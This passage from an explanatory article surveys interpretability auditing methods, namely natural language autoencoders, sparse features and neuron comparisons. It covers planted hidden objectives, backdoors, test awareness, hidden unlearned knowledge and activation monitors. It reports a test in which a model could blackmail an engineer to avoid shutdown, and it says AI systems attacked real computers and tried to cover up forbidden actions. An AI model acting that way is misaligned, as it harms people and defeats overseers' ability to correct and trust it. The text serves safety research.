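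The result also depended on the choice of layer and the grading rules. The output of an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned specific habits but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to use. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that the earlier rules gave too little. The new rules applied to auditors with SAEs as well, but the change makes the win rates hard to compare with those from earlier studies.

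The auditors' strategy mattered at least as much as their tools. Auditors who could search only the initial training data did better than those who could search everything. Those with all the data expected the cause to lie in the later stages of training and mostly looked there. Those with only the initial data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, so the NLA was mostly a distraction. The NLA mainly helped auditors connect a habit to its cause, and did not help them find significantly more of the individual habits.

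### False statements in explanations

An NLA's explanations can be plainly false. In the rhyming example, they quoted lines that were not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked explanations against the model's input texts and found that statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, an explanation named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Longer training did not reduce the rate of false statements.

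The researchers found that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, or if deleting it makes the reconstruction worse. The second sign is too noisy for checking individual statements. The researchers found both signs in statements about the text, which anyone can check. It is unknown whether the signs work equally well for statements about a model's plans or suspicions, which auditors care about most.

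Statements about whether a model treats a situation as a test are hard to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined explanations of 50 random tokens in each of a model's responses and counted the response as test-aware if any of the explanations mentioned a test. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the model was test-aware on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in 16% of tests of whether it would take destructive actions while coding. In ordinary Claude.ai conversations, the rate was below 1%.

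Under the rule of one in 50, if just one explanation in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of responses would wrongly count as aware. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that mistakes are rarer than one in 1,000, at least in those conversations. The rule can also miss awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the NLA detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, probably because the 50 tokens rarely fell on the relevant passage of a long response.

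Nobody can observe whether a model represents a situation as a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test questions to resemble requests from real users. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. This is reasonable evidence that the measure tracks something real, but it does not make 26% a reliable estimate of how often the model represents the benchmark as a test. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare situations.

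Computation limits how much text an auditor can search. An NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation at a single layer takes about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer conversations. An SAE or a linear probe needs less computation, so an auditor can run it on much more text. The auditor could use one of these to find suspicious passages, use an NLA to form a hypothesis about what is happening in them, and then test that hypothesis another way.

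Sparse features had not been much help to auditors who needed a hypothesis, but they helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check one about a case where Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator's output. The researchers had rigged the calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator. An attribution graph built from sparse features supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it influenced the answer more than the calculator's output did. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers did not interpret the case as a planned lie.

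### Auditing with ordinary neurons

Some researchers audit models without a dictionary or a second language model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) select ordinary MLP neurons by the passages that activate them and by what the neurons add to the residual stream. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search makes the selection, and neither needs labelled examples.

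Neurons chosen this way generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. They therefore have much the same weakness as SAE features when the target is known and someone can label examples of it. But using them requires no additional training, so an auditor can test a new idea about a model immediately.

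Shone and Dunlap look for hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They tested this on models with planted behaviours. Some had backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Others showed emergent misalignment or had picked up a trait from another model's outputs that never mentioned it. The comparison helped an auditor discover the trained behaviours and located neurons behind them. Fine-tuning appeared to reuse the neurons' existing functions. This makes the changes easier to interpret, because a description of a neuron from before fine-tuning remains useful afterwards.

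This method suits a developer who has the model from before and after fine-tuning and wants to know what fine-tuning changed. It is less useful to an outside auditor who has only the finished model. It also can't single out a behaviour that was present before fine-tuning, since that behaviour appears in both versions.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to audit unlearning, a safety measure in which developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Developers then check whether the model can still answer questions about the subject. In public models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous facts about cybersecurity, most of the unlearning methods tested seemed to have hidden the facts instead of removing them. Someone who only asked the models questions would have seen low scores and concluded that the knowledge was gone. Auditors could correct that conclusion by examining neurons,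 without a sparse model or a sparse dictionary.

### Judging methods by what they find

Results like these have persuaded two leading laboratories to judge interpretability by its practical use. On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, choose those where its skills help most, and measure progress by experiment. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the examples that influenced him.

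The team expects interpretability to be good at producing unexpected insights but poor at being complete or precise. The team would therefore rather gather evidence about one incident, such as whether a model that inserted a security flaw was scheming or confused, than try to prove that a model is safe in general. An incomplete dictionary is a much smaller problem for this work, because the auditor needs only the features that mattered in the incident. Ruling out hidden behaviour would require all of them.

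Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, built by splitting them into interpretable components. It now prioritizes research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that auditors may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to establish why.

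Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, because written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic warns that the explanations from an NLA, a tool that reads activations, can also be wrong, and its researchers try to confirm a finding by independent methods before they fully trust it. In the auditing game, an NLA greatly improved the chance of finding a planted objective, but the auditor still failed to find it in at least 85% of attempts.

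There is a strong case for judging methods by their results in audits. SAEs had good reconstructions and readable features for years before anyone compared them with a search engine in an audit, and in that comparison much of their apparent advantage disappeared. Such comparisons are needed because, across the 90 SAEs, readability scores only weakly predicted usefulness. Judging by results also lets researchers measure all the methods in the same way. They can count how often a neuron, a sparse feature or a paragraph of English leads an auditor to the right cause, even though the three are hard to compare as explanations.

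But an audit benchmark can only contain flaws that somebody knew how to plant. The auditing game has one hidden objective, and its documents describe that objective in words, which suits a tool that writes sentences. The tools might rank differently on a flaw that the model can't describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention backdoors as a possible example, because a model may be unable to state its own trigger even when other methods can detect it. Judging methods by current results also puts immature ones at a disadvantage. For example, no one can test a weight-sparse frontier model this way, because training one would cost too much.

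These experiments also lack the most direct test of sparse training, in which researchers would train a sparse and a dense model of similar ability, plant the same flaw in both, and give comparable auditors equal time with each. Both versions of the auditing game varied the auditors' tools or access while using a single dense model. Wong and colleagues compared sparse and dense versions of a network, but only the last layer differed, and the spurious cues came from the photographs, not from the researchers. Gao and colleagues used a sparse circuit to predict failures on long lists, but they chose the task themselves and had no second group looking for the same failure in a dense model.

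The comparison is feasible at a small scale. Drori has already trained sparse and dense models with the same architecture on the same stories, and someone could add a rule to those stories, such as using the wrong pronoun after one name. The difficulty is choosing a flaw that a very small model can learn but that auditors can't find by trying a few hundred sentences. If auditors can find the flaw in both models by simple testing, the experiment will show no benefit from sparsity, even if sparsity would help with flaws that are harder to trigger.
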